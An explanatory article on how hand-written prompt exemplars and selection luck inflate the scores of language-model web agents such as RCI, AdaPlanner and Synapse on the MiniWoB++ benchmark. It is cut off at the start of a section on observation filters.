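# Benchmark overfitting through hand-written prompt examples in the evaluation of language-model web agents

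## What is a web agent, and how does MiniWoB++ score it?

A web agent is a program that reads a web page and issues clicks and keystrokes to carry out an instruction, such as forwarding an email or booking a flight. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The score matters as a sign of wider ability, because a program that can complete forms on any website is useful to far more people than one that can complete a single simulated flight form.

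Benchmark overfitting occurs when developers fit an agent to a benchmark's own tasks, so that its score rises but its ability on other tasks does not. The idea is old in machine learning, where it usually concerns systems that learn from data. In 2023 it became relevant to a newer kind of agent, which runs on a general-purpose language model not trained for the benchmark. Several such agents approached or exceeded human scores on MiniWoB++, a suite of small simulated web tasks. Their developers had placed worked examples of those tasks in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers.

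### From instruction to outcome

An attempt starts with a plain-language instruction and a page open in a browser. The agent receives the page as HTML, the code the browser uses to draw it, or as a list of elements such as buttons, text boxes, labels and links. The browser stores these elements in a tree called the document object model (DOM). Some agents also receive a screenshot.

The *Basic Usage* guide in the Farama Foundation's current MiniWoB++ documentation gives a minimal example. The instruction is "Click button ONE." The list of elements includes a button with the text ONE and another with the text TWO, each with a reference number. The agent responds with an action, a click on element 4. The browser performs the click, and the software around the page returns the new state of the page, a reward, and a signal that the attempt is over. This task takes only one click. In a longer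 task, the agent reads the changed page and chooses another action, and repeats this until it completes the instruction, makes a fatal mistake or runs out of time. The full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

Agents differ in what they can see and do. The agent in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) could only click an element or type into it a string copied from the instruction. The agent in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) received the screen's pixels and the DOM, and it moved a mouse cursor and pressed keys as a person would. The agent in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) works from the HTML alone. All three groups reported results on the same tasks, though the job differed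 somewhat for each agent.

Longer tasks are harder because each step gives the agent another chance to make an error. Suppose an agent chooses correctly 95% of the time at each step, its errors are independent, and it cannot repair them. It would complete 95% of one-step tasks but about 51% (0.95^13) of 13-step tasks, the longest that Liu and colleagues list.

### Task templates and episodes

MiniWoB++ is an extended version of MiniWoB, a companion suite to the real-website tasks in *World of Bits* (2017). Shi, Karpathy and colleagues wanted agents to practise on the real web, but its pages change from day to day, so experiments can't be repeated exactly. They had crowdworkers write tasks for real websites and stored the web traffic, so that an offline copy would behave the same way each time. MiniWoB avoids the problem by using small artificial pages. Liu and colleagues extended it in 2018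 with harder tasks. They added forms whose fields change order, checkboxes that the instruction describes only by synonyms, and a version of the checkbox task with up to twelve targets. Each page measures 160 by 210 pixels.

Each MiniWoB++ task is a task template, a program that generates many versions of one task, called episodes. A random seed, a number that fixes the template's random choices, determines which episode appears, so two research groups can in principle test their agents on identical pages. However, according to the *Basic Usage* guide, 25 of the 128 environments now in the package can vary even with a fixed seed, for instance because of animations or differences in how browsers measure fonts.

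One of the easy templates is click-button, which shows a generated form and an instruction to click a particular button on it. The examples on the Farama Foundation's *click-button* page include "Click on the 'Ok' button" and the same sentence with "submit" in place of "Ok". Only the target changes in the instruction. An agent mostly needs to match a word in the instruction to a word on the page, and the template allows stray clicks on things that are not buttons.

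The book-flight template requires much more. A typical instruction on the Farama Foundation's *book-flight* page is to book the cheapest one-way flight from Anvik, Alaska, to New York on 23 December 2016. The origin, the destination, the date, and whether the user wants the cheapest or the shortest flight all vary, and Humphreys and colleagues put the number of possible versions at over 1.9 billion. The agent has to enter both airports, set the date, run the search, and compare the results. The results page is also long, and the agent must fit its HTML into a language model's limited input.

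Counts of the tasks in MiniWoB++ vary. Humphreys and colleagues used 104 tasks, and the package's count of 128 environments includes near-duplicates with the animations removed. The Farama Foundation's *Environments List* also contains 18 tasks "intended to be used as the hidden test set", such as ordering food from a menu and finding a contact in a phone book. The public website did not originally offer these 18 tasks.

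### How an attempt earns its score

Code in each template checks the outcome and issues a reward between −1 and 1 when the episode ends. In the original design, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reward* page, positive rewards shrink over time and some templates give partial credit. The sample script for "Click button ONE", for example, earns about 0.8 because it waits two seconds before clicking correctly. Most published work drops both features and counts each episode as either a success (+1) or a failure (−1).

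From these outcomes comes the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the instruction. If an agent succeeds in 47 of 50 episodes of a template, its success rate on that template is 94%. The headline figure for the whole suite is then the plain average over templates:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

where s₁ to s_K are the success rates on the K templates that the researchers chose to test. Every template has the same weight. A template called click-test, whose page has a single button to click, moves the average exactly as much as book-flight does.

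The number of episodes limits how well a success rate can distinguish good agents from very good ones. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran 50 episodes per task in *Synapse*, so one failure lowers the success rate on that task by two percentage points. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because an agent with a true success rate of 94% would succeed in all 50 episodes about one time in twenty. Averaging over dozens of templates smooths out much of this noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of which templates were chosen.

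MiniWoB++ is still in use. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, includes 125 MiniWoB++ tasks. By default, it runs one fixed episode of each task and puts no worked examples in the prompt. Hugging Face's *BrowserGym Environment* documentation presents the suite as a place to train agents as well as test them.

### Trained agents and prompted agents

The two main ways to make an agent good at such tasks are to change the model and to change only its input.

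Developers build a trained agent by using web tasks to adjust the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine its output. In imitation learning, training makes the network more likely to do what a person did in a recorded demonstration. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and training makes those that led to reward more likely. CC-Net, the agent of Humphreys and colleagues, combined both methods on all 104 tasks at once, with a very large collection of human demonstrations. In the results that Zheng and colleagues compiled, CC-Net averages 93.5%, compared with 30.5% for a version that learned only by imitation. A trained agent can also start as an existing language model, as WebN-T5 did before its developers trained it further on web demonstrations.

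Humphreys and colleagues considered whether their agent had simply memorised its tasks. They argued that it had not, because the tasks have far more possible versions than there were demonstrations, and because training on all the tasks together worked better than training on each alone, which suggests that skills carry over between tasks. This is a good answer for new episodes of familiar templates, but the training covered all 104 templates, so it doesn't show how the agent would do on one it had never practised.

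A prompted agent uses a general language model with unchanged weights, and only its prompt and the surrounding code steer it. Developers usually do this with exemplars, which are worked examples of a task that they put in the prompt for the model to imitate. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that must delete a file through a text terminal. The exemplars show earlier attempts in which the agent lists the files, reads the names, and deletes the one with the right ending. Given a new episode with a different ending and different file names, the model continues the pattern by typing the command that lists the files, waiting for the list, and deleting the file that matches.

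This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up how to do a task from examples in its input. Kim and colleagues describe it as biasing the model's output "without any parameter updates", so the model is unchanged if the developers remove the examples from the prompt.

Three prompted agents from 2023 shaped the later discussion. They all used this basic method but differed in their scaffold, which is the code and prompt text around the model.

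In RCI (recursive criticism and improvement), from Kim and colleagues, the model drafts a plan, looks for faults in it and writes a better one. It then proposes each action and revises it to fit the current page and the required format. In *AdaPlanner*, from Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), the model writes its plan as a short computer program with a check after each sub-goal. When a check fails, the model rewrites the plan and resumes from the point of failure. Synapse, from Zheng and colleagues, prompts the model with complete successful trajectories and does not use self-correction. It selects the trajectories from a stored collection, called an exemplar library, by their similarity to the current task. All three methods also relied on material that their developers had prepared specifically for MiniWoB++.

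### The reported averages

Zheng and colleagues collected the main results. The figures are now dated, since they describe agents built on the models available at the time.

| Agent | Year | Type | Tasks in the average | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 2022 | – | 104 | 93.5% |
| CC-Net | 2022 | trained | 104 | 93.5% |
| RCI | 2023 | prompted | 54 | 90.6% |
| AdaPlanner | 2023 | prompted | 53 | 92.9% |
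| Synapse | 2023 | prompted | 64 | 99.2% |

The averages in the last column can't be read as a ranking, even though Synapse's is well above that of the human participants, because they cover different sets of tasks, as the column beside it shows. Only the human participants and CC-Net were scored on the same set. The omissions were not random. Kim and colleagues, for instance, left out several tasks whose pages were too long for their model. On click-button, every entry in the table scores between 98% and 100%. On book-flight, the human participants and CC-Net both score 87% and Synapse scores 100%, while RCI and AdaPlanner have no score, so the task cannot lower their averages.

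The human figure comes from the paid participants whose demonstrations trained CC-Net, and it includes tasks at which they did badly for reasons unrelated to skill. They averaged 18% on a task with moving targets, most likely because of network delays, according to Humphreys and colleagues. "Human-level" on MiniWoB++ therefore means matching the average of these people, on this equipment, across these tasks. The first two rows must be averages of task scores rather than strict success rates, because CC-Net's entry for the terminal task is −0.01 and a success rate can't be negative.

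Synapse still rarely failed on the tasks tested. Its average of 99.2% over 64 tasks, with 50 episodes each, means fewer than 30 failures in 3,200 attempts, and 15 of those were in tic-tac-toe.

The tested tasks were public, however, and developers could study them for as long as they liked while writing prompts and code. The per-task results that Zheng and colleagues compiled, for their own agent and others, include none of the 18 tasks meant as a hidden test set. A new seed produces an episode with different names and dates, but developers may already know the template behind it well. A score of 99% could therefore mean that the agent can use web pages, or only that it was prepared for these ones.

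## How can a prompt overfit when no weights are trained?

The weights of a prompted agent stay fixed, but the designer who writes the prompt learns from the agent's failures. The designer runs the agent on some episodes, reads the failed trajectories, works out what went wrong, adds a hint, an exemplar or a few lines of code, and repeats this until the agent passes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of building a scaffold similarly. Each round puts some information about the tasks into the prompt, as training puts some into an agent's weights.

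Statistical learning theory applies to prompts too. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) treats a prompt as the result of a search fitted to a finite sample, and compares its error on that sample with its error on the whole population of cases. Overfitting is most common where examples are scarce. A prompt can hold less information than a network's weights, but a scaffold can also contain code that stores answers. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

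### What the choice of a prompt can add

Even a designer who only chooses between ready-made prompts is learning from data. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measured how much this choice improves performance. In the main test, models had to complete factual sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". The test covered 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 16 candidate wordings for each, and used nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. Each prompt included five solved examples.

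Earlier researchers had picked the prompt wording that did best on many labelled examples beyond those in the prompt. Perez and colleagues allowed only the five examples in the prompt, and applied two standard selection methods to them. One was cross-validation, in which the model predicts each example in turn from the others. Wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best wording, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. With the largest model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

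Perez and colleagues call the older practice "tuned" few-shot learning and their own setting "true" few-shot learning. They concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated what models can learn from a few examples, because many more examples had guided the choice of prompt. Some of the 5 to 7 points may be luck, since the best wording was the one with the highest test accuracy, but either way the examples used to choose it were not counted. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any design decision, and they regard trial and error with manual checking as a form of human supervision. For an agent with two exemplars per task, that count would also include every failed episode its designer read.

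### A definition, and two sources of the gap

Stated as a difference between scores, overfitting means that an agent scores higher on the tasks used in development than on the tasks that readers take the benchmark to stand for. The gap has two parts:

gap = (measured score − true success rate on the same templates) + (true success rate on the same templates − true success rate on the target tasks)

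The first bracket contains selection luck, which comes from keeping the prompt that scored best on a small sample. The second contains task-specific knowledge that helps only on the benchmark's own templates.

The second bracket can be positive even for an agent that nobody has tuned, because the target tasks are harder. The evidence that the prompt has overfit is that the gap grows during development. *TextReg* (2026) defines "prompt distributional overfitting" as optimisation that lowers the error on the training tasks while widening the gap to other tasks.

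### Selection luck

Suppose a designer writes ten variants of a prompt for one template, and all ten have a true success rate of 80%. The designer runs each variant on 50 episodes. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so scores of 74% and 86% are both unremarkable. The designer keeps the variant with the highest score. If the errors are independent, then

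expected best score ≈ p + κ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true success rate, n is the number of episodes, and κ is the average maximum of several draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws κ is about 1.54, which gives an expected best score of about 89% (88.3% by the exact binomial calculation). The designer records an improvement of almost nine points, although no variant is better than any other.

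The errors are usually not independent, because designers tend to test all the variants on the same episodes. A draw of hard episodes lowers every score and gives no variant an advantage. If half the variance of each score came from the shared draw of episodes, the expected best score would be about 86%.

Averaging over many templates doesn't remove the problem if the designer tunes the prompt for each template separately. Ordinary errors fall in both directions and cancel, but the winning prompt's score on each template is too high on average. With 54 templates, the number in RCI's average, the reported score would still be about 89%, and it would look very precise. If the designer instead chose one common prompt by its average over all 54 templates, luck would add only about 1.2 points, because the average is much less noisy than the individual template scores.

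Luck inflates a score less when the true success rate is already high. If ten prompt variants each had a true success rate of 95%, the best score among them on 50 episodes would be 99% on average. Selection luck could therefore account for a few points of a near-perfect average such as Synapse's, but it could not raise a mediocre agent's score to that level.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in an automated version of the designer's routine. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instruction, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed selection set of test items. They measured held-out accuracy on 600 other items not used for selection. The final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points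 when it had 256.

The starting instruction also matters. When Hu and Tang started the routine from an already competent instruction, reported gains in the runs with 16 items averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0. Both tasks were text classification, and the study's only other task was school arithmetic, so its figures don't transfer directly to web agents. An agent's attempts also vary from run to run, and Hu and Tang's model predicts a larger effect where such variation adds noise to each candidate's score.

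Leaderboards show the same effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows in simulations that a company can expect a higher score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers, if it privately tests more variants of a model before publishing one. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck inflates the top score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, by 0.9 points. This is much less than in the ten-variant example, largely because there are ten times as many tasks and the competing systems differ in real ability.

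Fresh seeds remove the luck of selection from the score. If the designer freezes the winning prompt and runs it on 50 new episodes, the expected score falls back to 80%. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an automated optimiser made a weaker check of this kind. It reran validation on its best prompt for a question-answering task, and the score was 4.2 points lower. If the designer resumes editing after seeing the lower score, however, the new episodes become part of development and are no longer a fresh test.

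### Task-specific knowledge

Suppose an agent's flight searches fail because it types the departure airport into the form but never picks it from the list of suggestions. The designer adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to click the suggestion, and the success rate rises from 60% to 90%. This gain is real and will recur on fresh seeds, because every episode of the template uses the same form. But on another airline's form, the sentence may be useful, irrelevant or harmful.

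*TextReg* describes this possibility for prompts in general. An optimised prompt can keep working on new samples from its original source but do worse on harder variants or related tasks. Such prompts often grow longer as they accumulate narrow instructions. Similarly, the optimiser in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* wrote during one run that "domain-specific additions hurt validation generalization even when they help train", and it spent the rest of that run removing material.

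Whether such knowledge counts as overfitting depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A company that wants to automate one form on one website has good reason to write instructions for that form. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reasoning for SteP, a web agent with hand-written routines for the tasks in the WebArena benchmark, but they call its leaderboard score misleading for anyone choosing an agent for other work.

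To test how well gains from automated scaffold design carry over to new tasks, Wang and colleagues divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving the scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, success on the test tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved scaffold. They read this as severe overfitting, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a separate run that used all 89 tasks for both search and scoring, single-attempt success rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose. The test set is also small, and because each task exists in only one version, the experiment can't separate luck from task-specific knowledge.

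Other studies have found similar results. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran optimisers in two phases, adding new tasks in the second. GEPA, a method in which a language model reads the agent's failures and rewrites the prompt, made strong gains in the first phase, but its changes helped little or reduced performance on the new tasks. *TransHarness* (2026) found that changes that improve performance on the source tasks can reduce it on a different benchmark.

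*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) found no systematic overfitting when its optimiser chose prompts by their training score on public benchmarks with plenty of labelled data. This fits the arithmetic above, since luck has little effect on scores in large samples. But the final test used held-out examples from the same benchmarks, so the result is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

### An experiment that separates the two

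Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, came closest to separating luck from knowledge. Their agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. They used GEPA to rewrite its two main prompts, with 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks for choosing the best prompts, and 500 test tasks. The three sets shared no topics. The chosen prompts raised the validation score by 0.202 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the test score by only 0.079.

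Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy scoring method. Nearly half of the prompts' text consisted of training questions copied word for word beside their answers, which could have explained the gap. But when they ran the agent on those same 24 questions, the gain was only 0.090, about the same as on unfamiliar topics. In two further runs the gap was 0.160 and 0.034, which is more variation than a stable effect of memorised answers would produce.

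The 24-question result is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.065 if gains varied as much there as on the test tasks. The design is stronger evidence for the conclusion, because the validation tasks shared no topic with the training tasks and the copied answers could hardly have raised the validation score. The result also shows that the presence of task-specific text in a prompt doesn't prove that the text raised the score. An exemplar that shows how to complete a form may help an agent far more than a list of facts it can look up anyway, so researchers have to run the agent with and without the material to find out whether it raised the score.

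### What developers need to hold out

A fair test must use material that played no part in development. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish four levels of generality, which the table applies to web agents. The more general the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more its held-out set should differ from what developers could see. The last column gives the result of their survey of 17 agent benchmarks, which did not include MiniWoB++.

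| Level | Claim about a web agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | It can book flights on this simulated form | New episodes of the same template | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | It can book flights even if the form changes | Altered versions of the task, such as a new layout | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | It can carry out tasks on the web | Whole tasks, including tasks on unseen websites | 1 of 8 |
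| Fully general | It can do web tasks and other kinds of work | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

"Domain" here means a whole field, such as web interaction or robotics. WebArena's developers use the word more narrowly, for types of website such as shops and forums.

The survey counted benchmarks whose developers had only announced a suitable held-out set, yet just 5 of the 17 qualified, and 7 had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level a benchmark's developers intended. They hold those developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because designing one benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than checking every agent for them. They also advise keeping the held-out set secret.

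A MiniWoB++ score on fresh seeds supports a distribution-specific claim. It rules out luck in the choice of prompt and shows that the agent can handle new names, dates and targets on a familiar page. A claim of "human-level" computer use is domain-general, and testing it requires templates and websites that the designers had not seen when they wrote the prompt.

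## What did the record-setting prompts contain?

The prompts of RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse combine general instructions with material written for particular MiniWoB++ templates. The general part of RCI's prompt describes five kinds of action: typing text, pressing a key, choosing an option from a list, moving the mouse over an element, and clicking an element. These instructions would work equally well on an airline's website. The task-specific part consists of solved examples, explanatory comments and, for one template, a change to the agent's procedure.

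### RCI: one procedure, with plans for each task

Kim and colleagues call RCI's three stages task grounding (writing and improving the plan), state grounding (fitting each action to the current page) and agent grounding (correcting the action's format). If the plan is to open Bob's email, for instance, the model finds the heading with Bob's name in the HTML during state grounding. The model can correct the format up to three times, and if the browser still can't carry out the action, the attempt fails.

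None of this depends on MiniWoB++, but the prompt also includes exemplars, which are short plans for the template the model is working on. According to Zheng and colleagues, RCI's code contains a fixed mapping from each task to its exemplars. The agent therefore never has to identify the kind of task, and its designers had to supply exemplars for all 54 tasks.

Some exemplars also contain explanations. In click-menu, the agent must choose an item from a menu that opens only when the mouse is over it. Kim and colleagues added the comment "we need to hover the mouse to expand the menu" to the exemplar plans. They found that explanations like this greatly reduce the number of exemplars needed. RCI scores 100% on click-menu, compared with 78% for AdaPlanner. The hint would probably help on real websites too, since many have menus that open the same way.

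The change for click-dialog-2 is harder to defend as a general improvement. In the failure that Kim and colleagues print, the model correctly chose the button labelled "x" in a dialog box, but the state-grounding step replaced it with the OK button. They removed state grounding for this template alone, and RCI's reported score on it is 100%. The overall score is an average over 54 templates, so the change added at most 1.9 points, and probably much less because the failure was only occasional. But they made the change after seeing failures on a template that counted towards the score, and on a new website nobody would know in advance which step to switch off.

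RCI's general procedure also contributed to its score. Kim and colleagues removed one kind of grounding at a time on nine templates, and each removal lowered the success rate by a similar amount overall. But the examples in the prompt are plans, so removing the planning stage probably removed much of their benefit too. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of planning from the value of the task knowledge in the examples.

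### AdaPlanner: strategies written as code

AdaPlanner's exemplars are short Python functions that show the model how to write its plan and the checks on it. Each check comes with an error message, which the model uses to repair the plan if the check fails. Sun and colleagues released nine MiniWoB++ exemplar files with the paper, named after the nine templates whose pages change during an attempt. Several of these exemplars contain far more than the format of an answer.

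In guess-number, the agent must find a number from 0 to 9, and the page shows whether the right number is higher or lower than each guess. RCI planned to try every number in order, which took more than 50 steps, and it sometimes lost its place. The exemplar that Sun and colleagues wrote for AdaPlanner contains a better strategy, guessing the middle of the remaining range. It starts with 5 and lists the remaining numbers as 6 to 9 if the target is higher and 0 to 4 if it is lower. AdaPlanner scored 88%, compared with 20% for RCI.

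In the login-user-popup task, a pop-up window can interrupt a login at an unpredictable moment. RCI sometimes failed to close the window, and scored 68%. AdaPlanner scored 98%. Its exemplar checks the page's HTML for the word "popup" after every step, and the error message includes the remedy: "you need to close the popup at the beginning of [Step 1]".

AdaPlanner can use feedback on any website, but its designers wrote part of the feedback in these two templates. In the login task, the page supplied new HTML, but the exemplar already contained the word to look for and the instruction to act on. On an unfamiliar page, the model would have to come up with a suitable check itself.

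The search-engine exemplar is even narrower. It contains a formula to calculate which results page holds the seventh result, then adds 3 to find that page's link in the navigation bar. Adding 3 works for this template's navigation bar but would fail on one arranged differently.

Task-specific text doesn't guarantee a better score. AdaPlanner's tic-tac-toe exemplar recommends the centre, then the top-left corner, then the bottom-right, but AdaPlanner won 48% of its games and RCI won 56%. The exemplars can't fully explain the gains on the other templates either, because the two agents also plan and repair their plans differently. When Sun and colleagues rewrote AdaPlanner's example solutions in ordinary language instead of code, its success rate on MiniWoB++ fell from 93% to 66%. The format clearly matters, although the rewritten examples may also have lost some of the checks.

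People wrote 38 of AdaPlanner's exemplars, and the agent found another 21 through what Sun and colleagues call skill discovery. The agent attempts a task with few or no exemplars, and any successful solution becomes a candidate. Sun and colleagues keep a candidate only if adding it to the prompt raises the success rate, because a solution may contain details of the one episode in which it worked. The filter can remove those details, but it keeps knowledge that works only on the template, such as the position of a button. It also automates the choice of a prompt by its score and, like manual selection, can keep an exemplar that scored well by chance.

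### Synapse: complete solutions to imitate

Synapse's exemplars are whole trajectories, so they take up a lot of space in the prompt. A separate filter makes room for them by shortening each page before it reaches the model. The model can write several actions in one response and wait for a new observation only when one is needed.

Zheng and colleagues print three exemplars for the terminal task, all of which include the comment "Note that it is not allowed to use *.xxx here". The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any file name in an ordinary terminal, so the comment gives the model a restriction that applies in this simulated one. RCI also scored 100% on the task, and its exemplar, as Zheng and colleagues show it, includes an instruction to type the file name, so the explicit warning may not have been essential.

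Zheng and colleagues used five exemplars for the book-flight task, more than for most tasks, to make the agent more reliable. One comment reads "For the airport code, you must use parentheses", so the model types (TVC) rather than TVC. Other comments give the current date as 12/31/2016, when the template's calendar starts, and work out how many times to click "Prev" to reach the right month. The exemplars also show that after typing an airport, the agent must press the down arrow and Enter to select it from the list of suggestions.

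The five exemplars cover the variations in the instruction well. They include all four combinations of city names and airport codes for the origin and destination. They ask for both the cheapest and the shortest flight, and their dates fall in October, November and December, which require two, one and zero clicks on "Prev".

In the attempt that Zheng and colleagues print, the agent must book the cheapest flight from Anvik, Alaska, to the airport MOT on 23 December 2016. The model's first response contains 11 actions, which complete the form and start the search. It also copies the exemplars' comment about the date, but changes the calculation to "December-December=0". After the filter extracts the lowest price, the second response clicks the matching button. Responding only twice leaves far fewer chances for error than choosing each action separately. But the first response relies on the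 details of this form, because a calendar that opened on another date would need a different number of clicks.

The hints are not cheating in themselves. A person would discover most of these details after a few attempts, and CC-Net could learn them from over 23,000 demonstrations per task. A sentence in a prompt supplies the same knowledge with far less data. However, Synapse scored 100% on book-flight after its prompt had told it how the form works.

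Zheng and colleagues credit the trajectory format for gains over RCI, from 20% to 100% on guess-number and from 58% to 98% on use-autocomplete. Their system, Synapse, also had a page filter and more exemplars than RCI, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the format alone contributed.

### What the exemplar counts leave out

All three groups present their agents as needing very few examples. The published counts are below.

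| Agent | Exemplars | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| RCI | two to three per task | Kim and colleagues, main text |
| RCI | under two per task on average | Kim and colleagues, appendix |
| RCI | 93 for 53 tasks (1.75 per task) | Sun and colleagues |
| RCI | 1.32 per task on average | Zheng and colleagues |
| AdaPlanner | 59 for 53 tasks (1.11 per task) | Sun and colleagues |
| Synapse | 3.45 per task on average | Zheng and colleagues |

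The four figures for RCI don't agree. Kim and colleagues also write that RCI used 120 times fewer samples than the 12,000 used for WebN-T5, which implies about 100 in total. That fits their lower figure and is close to Sun and colleagues' count. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as one exemplar. For example, AdaPlanner's prompt for email-inbox contains separate solutions for replying to an email, forwarding it and deleting it, which could count as one exemplar or three.

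Comparisons with trained agents are no more consistent. Sun and colleagues report that AdaPlanner used 600 times fewer samples than CC-Net, but by their own counts it used about 20,000 times fewer. They count more than 23,000 samples per task for CC-Net and 59 samples across all 53 tasks for AdaPlanner.

Even an exact count of exemplars would not accurately measure how much help an agent received. AdaPlanner's single guess-number exemplar contains a complete search strategy, and RCI used comments about hovering in place of further exemplars. The counts also omit the failed attempts that led designers to add such material, though Perez and colleagues would include those attempts.

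### How Synapse chooses its exemplars

Synapse replaces RCI's fixed mapping with a search through an exemplar library. The library covers 48 of the 64 tasks on which Zheng and colleagues tested the agent. The search depends on an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts receive similar lists. It works as follows:

1. Before testing, Zheng and colleagues take the instruction and starting page from five random seeds of each library task. The embedding model converts each of these 240 texts into a list of numbers.
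2. When a new episode begins, the embedding model does the same with its instruction and starting page.
3. The program finds the three library entries nearest to the new episode, measured by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the lists.
4. It takes the task that occurs most often among those three entries.
5. It loads all the exemplars for that task, together with the prompts for its page filter.

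If the three nearest entries come from enter-date, enter-date and click-button, for example, the model receives every enter-date exemplar and none for click-button.

For the 48 library tasks, this procedure amounts to recognising the template. The library contains five other episodes of the same template, with nearly the same wording and HTML, so the right match is usually easy to find. Zheng and colleagues justify choosing the most common task by citing the "clear task division" in MiniWoB++.

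The search is still an improvement on RCI's method. No one has to specify the task for Synapse, and designers don't have to write new exemplars for every variation. Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier agents made no use of obvious similarities between tasks, such as two email tasks that use almost the same page. The library is meant to let an agent reuse its knowledge of one task on a similar one, which would help an office assistant fill out an expense form slightly different from one it already knows.

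### The 16 "unseen" tasks

Zheng and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the library lets Synapse generalise to new tasks. Their evidence is that Synapse succeeds almost 100% of the time on 16 "unseen" tasks, for which the library has no exemplars. The table lists these tasks beside the library tasks that most resemble them. Zheng and colleagues point out the similarity within the email, form and checkbox groups, and the other pairings are based on the tasks' names. RCI had exemplars for every task on which it has a score.

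| "Unseen" task | Similar task in the library | Synapse | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| email-inbox | email-inbox-nl-turk | 100% | 98% |
| email-inbox-forward-nl | email-inbox-nl-turk | 100% | 100% |
| email-inbox-forward-nl-turk | email-inbox-nl-turk | 100% | 94% |
| multi-orderings | multi-layouts | 100% | 100% |
| click-checkboxes | click-checkboxes-large | 100% | 100% |
| click-checkboxes-transfer | click-checkboxes-large | 100% | 100% |
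| click-tab-2-hard | click-tab-2 | 98% | 76% |
| login-user | login-user-popup | 100% | 100% |
| enter-text | enter-text-dynamic | 100% | 100% |
| copy-paste | copy-paste-2 | 100% | – |
| simple-arithmetic | simple-algebra | 100% | – |
| choose-list | no close match by name | 100% | 100% |
| click-option | no close match by name | 100% | 100% |
| click-test | no close match by name | 100% | 100% |
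| click-test-2 | no close match by name | 100% | 100% |
| unicode-test | no close match by name | 100% | – |

Eleven of the 16 tasks have a close relative in the library. In AdaPlanner's prompts, for example, the exemplars that Sun and colleagues wrote for email-inbox and email-inbox-nl-turk have identical code and sender names, and differ only in the wording of the instructions. The code covers replying, forwarding and deleting, so the two "unseen" forwarding tasks require something that email-inbox-nl-turk already includes.

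In several pairs, the library also has exemplars for the harder version. An agent with exemplars for logging in despite pop-up windows, for example, should have little trouble when no pop-up appears. The main exception is click-tab-2-hard, where Synapse scored 98% without exemplars written for the task and RCI scored 76% with them. This is the best evidence in the table that exemplars can carry over to a harder variation. Zheng and colleagues attribute Synapse's one failure on this task to a search that returned the wrong exemplars.

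The "unseen" tasks were easier. Synapse failed once in 800 episodes on them, a success rate of 99.9%, compared with 98.9% on the tasks in its library. The gap was larger for RCI, which averaged 97.5% on the 13 "unseen" tasks it attempted and about 88% on its other 41. Synapse was therefore likely to do well on these tasks even if its exemplars carried over imperfectly.

The five tasks without a close match are weak evidence for the library. The click-test page has a single button, so a capable model hardly needs an exemplar. Choose-list is harder, since WebN-T5 scored only 26% on it, but RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse all score 100% and all have a special action for choosing an option from a list. The model's general ability and this action may explain the result better than the exemplars do.

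The 16 tasks support a claim at the level Kapoor and colleagues call task-specific: Synapse can cope when a familiar task changes slightly. To test whether it can handle a new kind of task, Zheng and colleagues would have to remove whole families of tasks from the library, such as every email task, and test the agent on those. Their experiments on Mind2Web, a collection of tasks from real websites, come closer to such a test, and there the library made almost no difference on unfamiliar kinds of website.

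## When does an observation filter solve the task for the agent?

An observation filter shortens or rewrites a page before the model sees it. Every filter has to separate the relevant parts of a page from the rest, and in some tasks that is most of the task. If an agent has to find the cheapest flight and the filter returns only that flight, the agent has little left to do.

### Why agents filter pages

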